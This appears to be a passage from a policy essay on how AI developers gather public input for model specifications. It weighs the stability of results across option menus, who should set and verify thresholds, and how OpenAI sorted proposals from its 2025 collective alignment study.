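Among people who had not done the interview, those who saw the map trusted the outcome more, by 0.71 standard deviations, and said they understood the decision better, by 0.77. They were also more willing to abide by it, by 0.34, though this effect narrowly missed the usual 5% significance level. The interview alone made people feel more heard, by 0.51, but had no significant effect on most other measures. Among those who had done the interview, the map raised trust by only about 0.18. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people felt more invested and so reacted more strongly to losing.

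The researchers had staged all the losses. They selected the profiles on the map so that average support matched the announced result. Supporters of the higher minimum wage saw a crowd that rejected it, and opponents saw a crowd that favoured it. This is a sensible way to study losing, but the map increased trust in outcomes that the researchers had fixed beforehand. A developer could win the same trust with selected evidence, so losers' consent cannot show that a menu was fair or that a result was stable.

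The follow-up interviews may be more useful for designing a real process. One participant complained that majority support was not a reason for a policy and asked whether the policy would be good for business. Others asked for vote counts, explanations and a chance to vote again. These requests fit Patty and Penn's emphasis on reasons and Riker's on being able to reverse a decision. The votes had no real consequences, so the experiment does not show how people would react to losing a decision that affected them.

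### Binding a developer or informing it

An outcome binds a developer if the developer must follow it even when it thinks the public chose badly, and informs the developer if it is one piece of evidence among others. OpenAI's collective alignment study only informed the company, whose staff adopted some of the proposed changes and rejected others. Anthropic went further by training a model on the public's principles, but it kept control of the cut-off and the final wording.

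A good poll can reveal a lot about public opinion without obliging anyone to act, and people can be bound by a fair lottery that reveals nothing about it. A developer is bound by a result only if it commits itself before the votes are in and gives up control of the options. It needs to know that the result is stable if it wants to learn from it, because an answer that different options would have reversed is weak evidence of what people think. A developer that says "the public decided" is claiming that the result is binding and that it shows what the public thinks, so it needs fair control of the options as well as a stability test.

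Binding votes also give people a stronger reason to exaggerate. Conitzer and colleagues describe someone who thinks a response deserves 3 out of 10 and expects two other people to each give it a 6. An honest rating would produce an average of 5. A rating of 0 would pull the average down to 4, closer to the 3 they want. The median would stay at 6 either way, so a developer that planned to be bound by ratings might prefer medians.

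Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, oppose using AI summaries of public opinion to make binding political decisions. They argue that no collective will exists independent of the procedure used to find it, so a summary should guide decisions rather than settle them. They add that voters can see how a ballot counts but not how a language model weighs their words, and that a model cannot take responsibility for the result. They also warn that anyone who claims to embody exactly what the people want can use that claim to silence opponents.

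These arguments concern governments, and they apply only partly to AI companies. When a government declines to be bound by an AI summary, elected representatives still make the decision, whereas a developer that declines leaves the decision to its own unelected staff. As a compromise, a developer could commit to either adopting the result or publishing its reasons for not doing so. This resembles the model of democracy that Revel and Pénigaud borrow from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, in which informal public debate raises issues and reasons, and formal institutions make decisions and justify them to citizens.

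### Who writes the options

When a developer writes the options itself, a proceduralist has no reason to treat the result as binding, however stable it is, because an interested party decided what people could choose. Testing more menus written by the same staff would not fix this. The votes can still inform the developer, especially when they go against it. If participants reject the developer's preferred response on a menu the developer wrote, a slanted menu is an unlikely explanation.

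Organisers could instead draw the options by lot from participants' proposals. Everyone then has an equal chance of putting an idea on the menu, and nobody can steer the result, as long as moderators do not remove proposals first. Of the three ways to produce a menu, this one gives the strongest procedural grounds for binding a developer to the outcome. However, a single draw can represent public opinion poorly. If the organisers draw 20 proposals, an idea that appears in 5% of proposals has a 64% chance of reaching the menu, and one that appears in 1% has an 18% chance.

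Common ideas have the opposite problem, because several versions may reach the menu. Conitzer and colleagues give the example of a group in which 52% prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one. If the Chinese restaurant's two floors are listed as separate options, its supporters may split 26% to 26%, and the Indian restaurant wins with 48%. Under the Borda count, duplicates can help an idea win. Suppose 52% prefer response X to response Y, but the menu contains two versions of Y. If 70% on each side prefer the first version to the second, that version gets 118 points per 100 voters and X gets only 104. Conitzer and colleagues note that some standard ways of training on human feedback implicitly use a Borda count. To report what the public thinks, organisers would therefore need to merge duplicates and repeat the draw several times.

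A language model's usual answers are slanted, so having one write the options does not make them neutral. Somebody also has to choose the model and write its instructions, and the developer may have built it. Revel and Pénigaud hope that language models will loosen organisers' control over how questions are framed, because people can answer in their own words, but that hope does not apply when a model writes the answers people choose from.

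A proceduralist would want someone independent to choose the model and its instructions, and would let participants add options. For a developer that only wants to learn what people think, menus written by a model are the easiest to test, because producing another takes little work. If people prefer the same kind of response on ten menus from different models and instructions, the developer can report that preference with some confidence, though people might have preferred something that all ten menus left out. If the preference changes from menu to menu, it can report what people chose from each one but should not say that the public decided.

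## Responsibility: who sets and checks the standard

Before a developer can promise to follow a stable result, somebody has to define what counts as stable. Somebody also has to run the process, verify the result and decide what follows from it. One organisation can do all four jobs, and AI developers have so far kept most of them in-house.

### Who does the jobs now

In its collective alignment study, OpenAI chose the prompts, analysed the answers and decided which proposals to adopt. Its staff separated clarifications, where participants wanted something that the Model Spec already implied, from changes of principle. OpenAI says it is less likely to adopt changes to rules with more authority, which is a kind of threshold, though not a numerical one. This makes sense where mistakes are serious, but it also gives the public the least influence over the rules that users cannot override.

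OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad or unspecified audience, whatever the topic. Participants also supported more tailored political content, which OpenAI refused because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. OpenAI put off a decision on erotica for consenting adults, which participants also supported. Both responses may well be right, since participants never considered the wider risks. But nobody outside the company can check whether OpenAI would have given the same scrutiny to a popular proposal that suited its product plans.

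In September 2026, Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI in practice* (2026) announced a public consultation on a draft code of conduct for its models. The draft contains red lines that users cannot override, such as a ban on helping with cyberattacks. Gibson's *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (2026) reports that the consultation was to last six weeks and that Microsoft would use the revised code to guide development from 2027.

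This kind of consultation invites anyone to comment on a single draft, so it has neither a sample of the public nor a second option set. Gibson mentions no rule for how many comments, or whose, would be enough to change a red line. Microsoft has no duty to answer the comments, whereas a US government agency consulting on a regulation must answer the significant ones, and a court can strike the regulation down if it does not.

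Anthropic ran its process with the Collective Intelligence Project, but none of the three companies appears to have asked an outside body to set a robustness threshold or verify the result.

### How a threshold can serve the developer

A developer has a stake in which public views reach its model. OpenAI lists three goals behind the Model Spec: helping users, preventing serious harm, and maintaining its "license to operate." The last is a normal aim for a company, but it could make some popular opinions unwelcome to the developer.

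Whoever sets the threshold can favour or block an idea without changing any votes. Suppose organisers run a process with each of ten acceptable menus and count how many of the resulting constitutions include a given idea. The table shows how often the idea would pass under three rules, depending on the true probability that a randomly drawn menu leads to its inclusion.

| Rule | Idea included 50% of the time | 80% of the time | 95% of the time |
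|---|---|---|---|
| At least 5 of 10 menus | 62% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| At least 9 of 10 menus | 1% | 38% | 91% |
| All 10 menus | 0.1% | 11% | 60% |

A developer could favor the outcome it wanted by choosing between rules that each sound reasonable on their own. If it disliked an idea with an 80% inclusion probability, it could require all ten menus and keep the idea out about nine times in ten. If it liked an idea that depended entirely on the menu, it could require only five and would probably get the idea in.

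In 2004, 160 citizens drawn by lot in British Columbia, Canada, spent most of a year studying electoral systems and recommended a new one by 146 votes to 7. The province had already decided that the change would need 60% of the vote in a referendum. It won 57.7%, with majorities in 77 of the 79 districts, and failed. The politicians who set the threshold had been elected under the system the reform would have replaced. This doesn't show bad faith, since the governing party had itself promised the assembly, and many people think a change to voting rules should need more than a bare majority.

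A developer can benefit from not setting a threshold in advance. OpenAI described 80% agreement with its ranker as people largely agreeing with the Spec. It had not said beforehand what figure would count as disagreement, so readers cannot tell whether it would have described 65% the same way.

The two errors also affect the developer differently. When public input fails a test, the rules that staff wrote usually stay in force, so a threshold that is too high does the developer little harm. Registering a single threshold for all principles before the vote makes it somewhat harder to block a particular idea, but staff may still be able to predict how people will vote. OpenAI's staff, for example, could probably have guessed that many participants would want looser rules on erotica. It is safer for someone other than the developer to choose the threshold.

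### Choosing who sets the threshold

There are at least six candidates for the four jobs, and each is weak somewhere.

| Candidate | Competence | Independence from the developer | Access to data | Answers to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Knows the model, may lack survey expertise | None | Complete | Its owners |
| Contracted evaluator | High | Weak if the developer picks and pays it | What the contract allows | Its client |
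| Standards body | High | Depends on who funds it | None by right | Its members |
| Regulator | Little experience of public input | Strong, but open to political pressure | Can demand it where the law allows | Legislature and courts |
| Citizens' assembly | Needs time and expert briefing | Strong if others fund it | What its organisers supply | Nobody, once members go home |
| Participants | Know what they meant | Strong | Their own answers | Nobody |

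The best precedent for setting the threshold is in drug regulation. A company can ask the FDA to agree to the design and analysis of a decisive trial, including the sensitivity analyses, before the trial begins. The FDA can withdraw from the agreement only if it identifies a substantial scientific problem after the trial has started. In 2013 it withdrew from an agreement with the drug company Amarin, whose trial measured whether a purified fish oil lowered fats in the blood, because other trials had by then cast doubt on whether lowering those fats prevented heart attacks. An agreement for public input would also need narrow grounds for withdrawal, written down in advance.

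No regulator sets or checks the standard for public input to AI, and giving one that role carries a risk. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) describes how President Trump threatened AI companies with criminal and regulatory action if they tried to slow development, and how the Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation of the industry at about the same time. A government with that much leverage could press for a threshold that kept out opinions it disliked.

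Austin reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google plan to fund a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which would coordinate safety testing and incident reports. They modelled it on FINRA, the organisation through which US brokers regulate themselves. Austin objects that FINRA works only because a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it, and that the new body has no equivalent overseer. The piece argues for more democratic control, but the objection is fair, since FINRA has to submit its rules to the commission, which can reject them. The tasks Austin lists for the new body do not include public input.

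Other proposals would bring in citizens. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), an essay written with Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang, calls for an assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and national governments. The assembly would consider how fast companies should develop the most powerful systems, not how a chatbot should answer. But the reasoning applies more broadly. *Scaling Laws* (Landemore, 2026), a podcast interview, discusses why officials, experts and companies should not be the only ones to decide what AI is for and where its limits lie.

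The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign with supporters such as the Ada Lovelace Institute, wants community assemblies and global deliberation to be central to international AI governance. As of September 2026, it had an interim secretariat and was still designing a toolkit for such assemblies. It may become a good source of trained organisers, but it could not yet certify anything.

British Columbia's assembly suggests that lay people can master a technical subject if they have months to do it. An opinion poll would be a poor substitute for an assembly, because polls give only broad indications of how people judge competing proposals (Frazier 2026, *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*), and few respondents would know what a 90% reappearance rate implies. Statisticians could show assembly members a table like the one above and explain how many participants each rule would require. The members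 could then decide which errors they would rather accept. They could not do this for every revision, because OpenAI usually writes the Model Spec to describe behaviour no more than three months ahead. One general threshold, reviewed every year or two, would be more practical.

### Running the process and verifying the result

In its 2020 good-practice principles for deliberative processes, the OECD recommends that a team at arm's length from the commissioning authority run the process and have the final say on procedure. Under that rule, a developer could advise on what training can achieve, but the outside team would decide which statements to keep. The Collective Intelligence Project came close to this role when it moderated the statements for Anthropic, but it did not have the final say over the constitution.

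Choosing a verifier is harder, because the people with the right skills often work for the companies they check. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) describes a new profession of AI evaluators who audit systems for the companies that make them, and reports that California and dozens of countries want to make such audits mandatory. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Landemore argues that evaluators cannot reassure a company's rivals if the company hires them and defines the risk thresholds they apply. They also would not reassure members of the public who suspected the company of filtering their views.

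An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much the way auditors are hired, paid and checked can affect their reports. Factories there hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had engineers repeat a sample of their measurements. In results published in 2013, these auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and their factories cut pollution. The researchers made several changes at once, so it is unclear which mattered most, but all of them would be easy to copy. For example, AI developers could pay into a common fund, and a body they did not control could assign each audit at random.

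Even an independent auditor would need the records of OpenAI's internal review to check why staff turned proposals down. OpenAI has promised access to safety evaluators and could extend that access to these records.

Some checks need no numerical threshold. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (May 2026), Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues treat a finished AI system as a kind of voting rule that turns people's preferences into behaviour, and propose judging it by the conditions that social choice theorists apply to voting rules. For example, an auditor might check that the system never gives response B when every participant preferred response A. A system that fails such a test is defective, however stable its principles are. Bachmann and colleagues do not propose particular institutions, and a system could pass many such tests while still depending heavily on the menu.

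### Deciding what follows

The developer will probably keep this job, since only it can train the model and it is legally responsible for the product. Outsiders can still limit how it uses that power. Under the OECD's principles, an authority that commissions a deliberative process should publicly commit to acting on the recommendations or responding to them in good time. A developer that makes this commitment should also name the people who will respond.

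Participants are well placed to judge the response to their input. In 2019 and 2020, 150 French citizens drawn by lot prepared proposals on climate policy, which President Macron had promised to pass on "without filter". They met again in February 2021 and gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for its handling of their proposals. The score had no legal force, but it made it difficult for the government to claim it had done what the citizens asked. OpenAI could have asked its participants to grade the final wording in the same way, which would also have tested whether OpenAI had understood them. Participants may overvalue their own proposals, so a low score doesn't prove bad faith, but it is a reason to look further.

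Participants can judge a result only on behalf of the people the organisers recruited. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), the report of a meeting of more than 45 specialists, found too few ways for the communities most affected by AI's harms to take part. Participants might be satisfied with a result that ignores those communities if the organisers recruited no one from them.

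### Disclosure rules and European law

Outsiders can check a result without an official verifier if they have enough information, and survey researchers have long relied on this. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) requires its members to disclose who paid for a survey, the exact questions and response options, how they found respondents, how many took part, and how they weighted and processed the data. AAPOR sets no pass mark, so a poor survey can comply as long as its weaknesses are visible.

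For public input, an equivalent list would include:

- the options each participant saw, in order
- the version of any language model that wrote or summarised them, with its instructions
- every removal, merge and rewording
- all earlier runs on the same question
- the reason for rejecting each proposal that met the threshold.

Huang and colleagues already disclosed much of the first three. The last item would change OpenAI's practice most.

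Disclosure rules are easy to adopt, but they depend on companies caring about their reputations. When the polling firm Strategic Vision would not disclose basic facts about its polls for the 2008 US primaries, AAPOR could do little more than publicly rebuke it. A regulator could make disclosure compulsory without deciding what the public ought to want.

The EU's AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models to document their main design choices and what they designed the model to optimise. It also encourages voluntary codes of conduct that promote stakeholders' participation in design. But it does not appear to set any standard for how developers should collect public views on a model's behaviour, or how stable those views should be.

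The code of practice that accompanies the Act, published in July 2025, comes a little closer. Companies that sign its safety chapter must tell the EU's AI Office which principles their most capable models should follow and how the models should rank them. They do not have to say whose views the principles reflect. Under IEEE 7000, a technical standard that an engineers' association published in 2021, designers are asked to collect stakeholders' values and trace them to design requirements. A design team could follow it fully without finding out whether a second group of stakeholders would have named the same values. The AI Office already receives the principles, so asking companies to add the source of each one and the result of any stability test would be a small extension.

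### The regress objection

Choosing a threshold is a value judgement. A higher threshold reduces the risk of training a model on a result that only reflects the options people were offered, but increases the risk of discarding what people really want. If the public should decide questions of value, it should decide this one. But that decision would also depend on which options were offered and who organised the process, so it would need its own threshold, and so on without end.

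Bachmann and colleagues accept the first part of this argument. They think people should decide democratically how much weight each group's preferences get at each stage of development, perhaps through a deliberative council with expert advisers. Otherwise, a company could use technical arguments to override the public. They do not explain who would authorise the council's rules.

The regress objection applies equally to a threshold set by the developer, because that choice is also a value judgement. Having no threshold still leaves the judgement to staff, who can accept any result they like. The objection therefore gives no reason to prefer the present arrangement.

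It may also end sooner than it seems. A threshold is a number, and numbers are easier to vote on than principles. Suppose each of 101 assembly members names the share of menus under which a principle must reappear, and each prefers figures closer to their own. The median figure would then beat any other in a majority vote, so the majority cycles that can occur in votes among three chatbot responses cannot arise. Nobody has to write a menu, because members can name any figure.

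This works less well if some members would accept either a strict test or none, because they think a mediocre test gives false assurance. The experts' briefing could also pull everyone towards a particular figure. Organisers could check for this by giving two random halves of the assembly different briefings. If one half settled on 80% and the other on 90%, the difference would matter only for principles whose results fell between those figures. A principle that appeared under all ten menus would pass either way, and one that appeared under three would fail. Publishing the count for every principle would show readers which ones depend on the choice of threshold.

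Some first step will still lack prior approval, as happened when the United States replaced its first constitution. That constitution, the Articles of Confederation, could be changed only if all 13 states agreed, but the men who drafted its replacement in 1787 decided that nine would be enough to bring the new one into force. No existing rule allowed this. The new constitution gained its authority afterwards, as the remaining states joined and people came to accept it. A provisional threshold for public input could also start without prior approval and gain authority as people come to accept it.

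However, the new constitution did not bind a state until that state had ratified it, whereas a widely used AI model can affect people who never agreed to its rules. A provisional threshold should therefore have an expiry date, and someone other than the developer should decide whether to renew it.

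## Failure: what to do with results that do not pass

A result can miss the threshold because reruns show that it changes by more than the equivalence margin, or because the reruns are too small to show whether it does. These two failures call for different responses.

Take a statement that 88% of 139 voters supported in a first run, with a margin of 10 points. The table shows three possible second runs of the same size.

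| Support in the second run | 90% interval for the difference | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | −3.7 to 9.7 points | Stable |
| 83% | −1.9 to 11.9 points | Not established |
| 62% | 17.9 to 34.1 points | Unstable |

If support in the second run is 83%, the true difference could be zero or larger than the margin. Collecting four times as many votes would probably resolve this uncertainty. With the same percentages, the interval would shrink to between 1.5 and 8.5 points, and the statement would pass. If support is instead 62%, extra votes would only give a more precise estimate of the instability.

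Suppose a developer wants ideas that at least 80% of acceptable menus would include. If one of two menus includes an idea, the result is inconclusive, because an idea that just meets the standard would appear in exactly one of two menus 32% of the time. If only five of ten menus include it, the developer can reasonably conclude that it falls short, because an idea that just meets the standard would appear in five or fewer only about 3% of the time.

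When a test is inconclusive, the developer should keep collecting votes or menus up to a limit fixed in advance, much as election auditors enlarge their sample. It shouldn't announce that the public has no settled view. When a test shows real instability, the developer has to find out what changed and decide how much of the result it can still use.

A developer that keeps its own text after either kind of failure can defeat almost any proposal by running a test too small for even a stable statement to pass. The registered plan should therefore set a minimum test size as well as a pass mark.

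### Asking participants again

Two menus can produce different results because each lacks an option the other has. Organisers can then merge the menus and hold another vote, which lets people compare options that have never appeared together.

Merging the menus, however, gives people more statements to vote on. Two menus of 275 statements with nothing in common would make 550 statements, and the votes cast in Collective Constitutional AI would give each one about 70 votes instead of 139. It would be better to vote only on the ideas in dispute. If 20 ideas reached only one of the two lists, 500 people could each judge all 20, giving every idea 500 votes.

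The result from the merged menu needs testing too. If a statement's support depended on which other statements appeared with it, that support may change again on the merged menu. A developer could also keep merging menus and holding votes until it liked the result. To prevent this, the plan should allow only one vote on a merged menu and say in advance how the organisers will use it.

Organisers can instead show participants the rival outcomes and ask them to choose. This lets the people whose views are in question decide between the runs, and with only two outcomes there can be no majority cycle. It is also practical, since many participants will return. Hitzig and colleagues persuaded 685 of their roughly 1,000 original participants to take part in CoVal's follow-up study. If the public split 55 to 45 between two outcomes, a random sample of 685 people would show a statistically significant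 majority about three times in four.

Few people will carefully compare two lists of 75 principles. Organisers could show them pairs of responses from models trained on each list, or from a grader that applies each list, in cases where the two differ. They should also recruit some new people, since those who return may be the most committed. A 51 to 49 vote would pick a list but give the developer little mandate to use it.

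### Using less of the result

A developer can keep only the principles that appear in every run, so that each has repeated support and nobody has to choose between rival lists. But this rule favours vague principles and penalises thorough testing. An idea that 95% of acceptable menus would include has a 60% chance of appearing in all of ten runs but only a 36% chance of appearing in all of 20, so a developer that ran more tests would end up with a shorter list. Requiring a principle to appear in a fixed share of runs, such as 90%, avoids most of this penalty.

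The principles that pass may also work badly together. Suppose telling users the truth about a diagnosis wins support in every run, but an exception for users who have asked not to know wins support in only half. Keeping only the first would create a harsher rule than many participants wanted. Organisers should therefore test a rule and its exceptions as one item.

Developers can also use the input to evaluate models without training on it. A mistake then produces a misleading report but doesn't change what users see, and analysts can check which criteria affect the conclusion. Hitzig and colleagues used CoVal this way to compare five models from the GPT-5 family. In one example, a parent wanted to talk to their child about the family's beliefs on being gay. GPT-5 Thinking met all four criteria, while the chat version met only two because it did not encourage the parent to express unconditional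 love and did not provide conversation starters and a short script.

Hitzig and colleagues point out that someone who objects to the criterion on unconditional love can remove it and see whether the models keep their order. In this case they do, with one model scoring three out of three and the other two out of three. If the criterion on conversation starters is also removed, the models tie. A developer could run the same check with criteria from different menus and report only the comparisons that hold under every menu.

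The boundary between evaluation and training is weak, though. If staff adjust a model until its score improves, or use the score to pick which version to release, the public's criteria have still shaped the model, so an unstable result should not decide a release.

A developer should publish the spread of results whatever else it does, because this is the least risky choice. Readers can then see that an idea reached the constitution under only four of the ten menus, and judge it for themselves. CoVal's full version similarly preserves disagreement within a single run by keeping criteria that conflict. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the condensed version often reflects the dominant perspectives among their participants. But publishing the spread doesn't determine how a model should answer the next user. Somebody still has to choose a behaviour, and publishing ten results doesn't resolve that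 choice if the developer then quietly trains on one.

### Several defaults and user settings

In its collective alignment study, OpenAI suggests that future work could define several defaults, each reflecting different values. OpenAI already lets users and outside developers override its defaults, but not its hard rules. Tone and style are the easiest defaults to change, because a model may infer the user's preference from the conversation. Changing a default such as objectivity takes an explicit instruction.

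Settings work well when people want different things. If 60% prefer brief answers and 40% prefer long ones under every menu of options, the result is stable, and a setting can satisfy nearly everybody. Settings work less well when the same people want brief answers under one menu and long ones under another, because the settings page is also a menu and its wording could sway them just as easily. Still, users who can try both versions and switch back learn something they could not learn from a survey.

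Somebody also has to choose the default setting, which matters because many users will never change it. A setting is fair only if its effects fall mainly on the person who chooses it. When a user switches on tailored political persuasion, the effects fall mainly on the people who receive the messages.

### When the developer's own text takes over

Discarding a failed result is simple, and it removes the temptation to try one more analysis to make a favourite finding pass. But the developer's own text then stays in force, and usually nobody has tested whether a second team of staff would have written the same thing. A threshold that applies only to public input therefore favours the developer.

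Discarding an unstable result can even preserve the one option that participants rejected every time. Suppose a developer's current rule is to refer all risky medical questions to a doctor. In the first run, participants choose "answer with warnings", and 70% prefer it to the current rule. In the second, they choose "answer in full", and 72% prefer that to the current rule. Most participants in both runs want to replace the rule, and only their choice of replacement differs, but the developer discards the result as unstable and keeps the rule.

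To avoid this, organisers can include the current rule in every menu and separately test whether people want to replace it. If people want to replace it in every run, the developer has good grounds for a change, even if it has to choose the new rule itself. The developer can also test its own rule by asking a second team to write one from the same brief. If the two teams write opposite rules, the developer can't claim that its staff's version is more stable than the public's.

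The developer can reasonably reply that it doesn't claim its own text represents the public. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the company says it writes the Model Spec and sets the boundaries. Anyone who dislikes a rule therefore knows whom to criticise. If OpenAI said that the public had chosen the rule, critics would seem to be arguing with the public, even though the outcome might have depended on which four responses a language model happened to write.

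This is a strong argument against presenting an unstable result as the public's view. It doesn't show that the staff's rule is better, and it holds only if people can read that rule. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025) listed no detailed specification for models from Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. A company that publishes no specification can't defend its default by saying that the rule has a known and accountable author.

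The objection and the reply are compatible if the developer sets one threshold for using an idea and a higher one for saying that the public chose it. The developer could then adopt a promising but unstable proposal as its own decision, explain that participants suggested it, and publish how the result varied.

### Thresholds graded by stakes

How much stability a developer should require before using an idea depends on what a mistake would cost. Let $q$ be the probability that a proposed change is sound, meaning that people would still support it under other acceptable menus and after hearing about the risks. Let $L_A$ be the loss from adopting an unsound change and $L_K$ the loss from keeping the old rule when the change was sound. Adopting has the lower expected loss when

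$$(1-q)L_A<q\,L_K,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad q>\frac{L_A}{L_A+L_K}$$

Suppose the evidence puts $q$ at 80% for each of two proposals. One would make a chatbot's default tone warmer, and the other would let the chatbot write political messages tailored to particular people. The losses below are invented and in arbitrary units.

| | Warmer tone | Tailored political persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from wrongly adopting | 1 | 20 |
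| Loss from wrongly keeping the old rule | 1 | 2 |
| Probability required | 50% | 91% |
| Expected loss from adopting | 0.2 | 4.0 |
| Expected loss from keeping the old rule | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Better choice | Adopt | Keep the old rule |

The evidence is equally strong for the tone setting and the targeted campaign feature, but only the tone setting qualifies. Users who dislike a warm tone can ask for a different one, and the developer can restore the old default. A targeted campaign affects people who never chose the setting, and withdrawing the feature afterwards can't undo its effect on an election.

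$L_A$ depends on how reversible the change is. The 20 units might consist of four units of harm a month for the three months the developer needs to notice and reverse the change, plus eight units of harm that it can't undo. If monitoring cut the three months to one, $L_A$ would fall to 12 units and the required probability to 86%. A limited trial would reduce the monthly harm, which would lower the required probability further.

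Being too restrictive also does harm. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, warns in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) that a model that refuses to engage in political criticism may suppress expression in every product built on it, without users realising. That concern applies more directly to a ban on political criticism than to a ban on targeting individuals. But if the loss from wrongly keeping the old rule were six units instead of two, the required probability would fall to 77%, and the proposal on persuasion would qualify. Whoever estimates the losses can therefore decide the outcome, so the developer shouldn't estimate them alone or after seeing the votes.

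Reading $q$ directly from the reruns would also be a mistake. An idea that appears under eight of ten menus doesn't have an 80% chance of being sound, because all ten menus might omit the same risk.

Stricter thresholds for serious matters could leave the public deciding only about tone. More testing could partly solve this, and the same calculation shows how much it is worth. Even with the better choice, the expected loss is 0.2 units for the tone setting and 1.6 for political persuasion. Evidence that removed all doubt would save that loss, so further testing is worth up to eight times as much for the political rule. A developer that demands 91% certainty should pay for a study large enough to reach it.

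### How OpenAI sorted its 2025 proposals

OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), an AI vendor's summary of the collective alignment study, lists the main proposals that OpenAI adopted, deferred or set aside, and why. The table's last column shows what the Model Spec contained in October 2025.

| Proposal | Decision | Reason | Model Spec in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic | Adopted | Clarified an existing rule | New wording |
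| Allow more tailored political content | Set aside | Risk of targeting individuals on a large scale | Ban remained |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | Needed more research and product work | Limit remained |

OpenAI adopted a small change that removed some doubt about which topics its permission for political content covered. In the April 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI already allowed "general persuasive political content", including content for or against a particular politician or party, as long as it did not exploit the characteristics of a person or group. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI allowed political content for "an unspecified or broad audience" and added that this applied regardless of the topic. Under both versions, a model may write a persuasive speech for a candidate but not a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities.

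The October version also adds an example in which a model writes a paragraph criticising conversion therapy. Criticism of pseudoscience was one of the topics where participants' disagreements with the Spec were concentrated, so the survey may have prompted the example, but OpenAI could have added it for other reasons.

None of these decisions depended on a stability test. OpenAI's reasoning for refusing to allow tailored political content resembles the expected-loss argument, because reviewers considered whether looser rules could enable mass manipulation and whether a model could reliably infer a user's intent. Even a very stable result might not have outweighed those risks. OpenAI could have made the decision easier to examine by saying what evidence would change it.

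OpenAI deferred the change on erotica mainly because of practical obstacles, which more votes or menus would not have removed, rather than uncertainty about public opinion. OwnYourAI reports that a large share of participants supported the change and that it matched what OpenAI already intended. OpenAI said in the April version that it was exploring a "grown-up mode", and it repeated the passage almost word for word in October. Without a review date and a stated condition for going ahead, a deferral like this has the same effect as a refusal, so it needs both.

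Training can lag behind the Spec, so anyone who wants to know what the survey achieved has to test the models as well. In October 2026, OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* a reorganisation of the Spec around five values. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

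OpenAI did not check its final proposals with the participants, and it acknowledges that it may have misunderstood what they meant. It had the means to ask them, since in February 2025 it described pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed proposed rules as well as model behaviour.

A final check could have shown people the old and new wording on political content, along with one response that only the old wording would permit and one that only the new wording would. If the staff couldn't find any such response, they would have learned that the change made no practical difference. The check could also have covered erotica, which OpenAI notes that participants judged without considering children's safety or emotional reliance on a chatbot. If support had remained after people considered those risks, OpenAI would have had a stronger case for doing the product work sooner. If support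 had collapsed, the company could have set the proposal aside with the participants' agreement.
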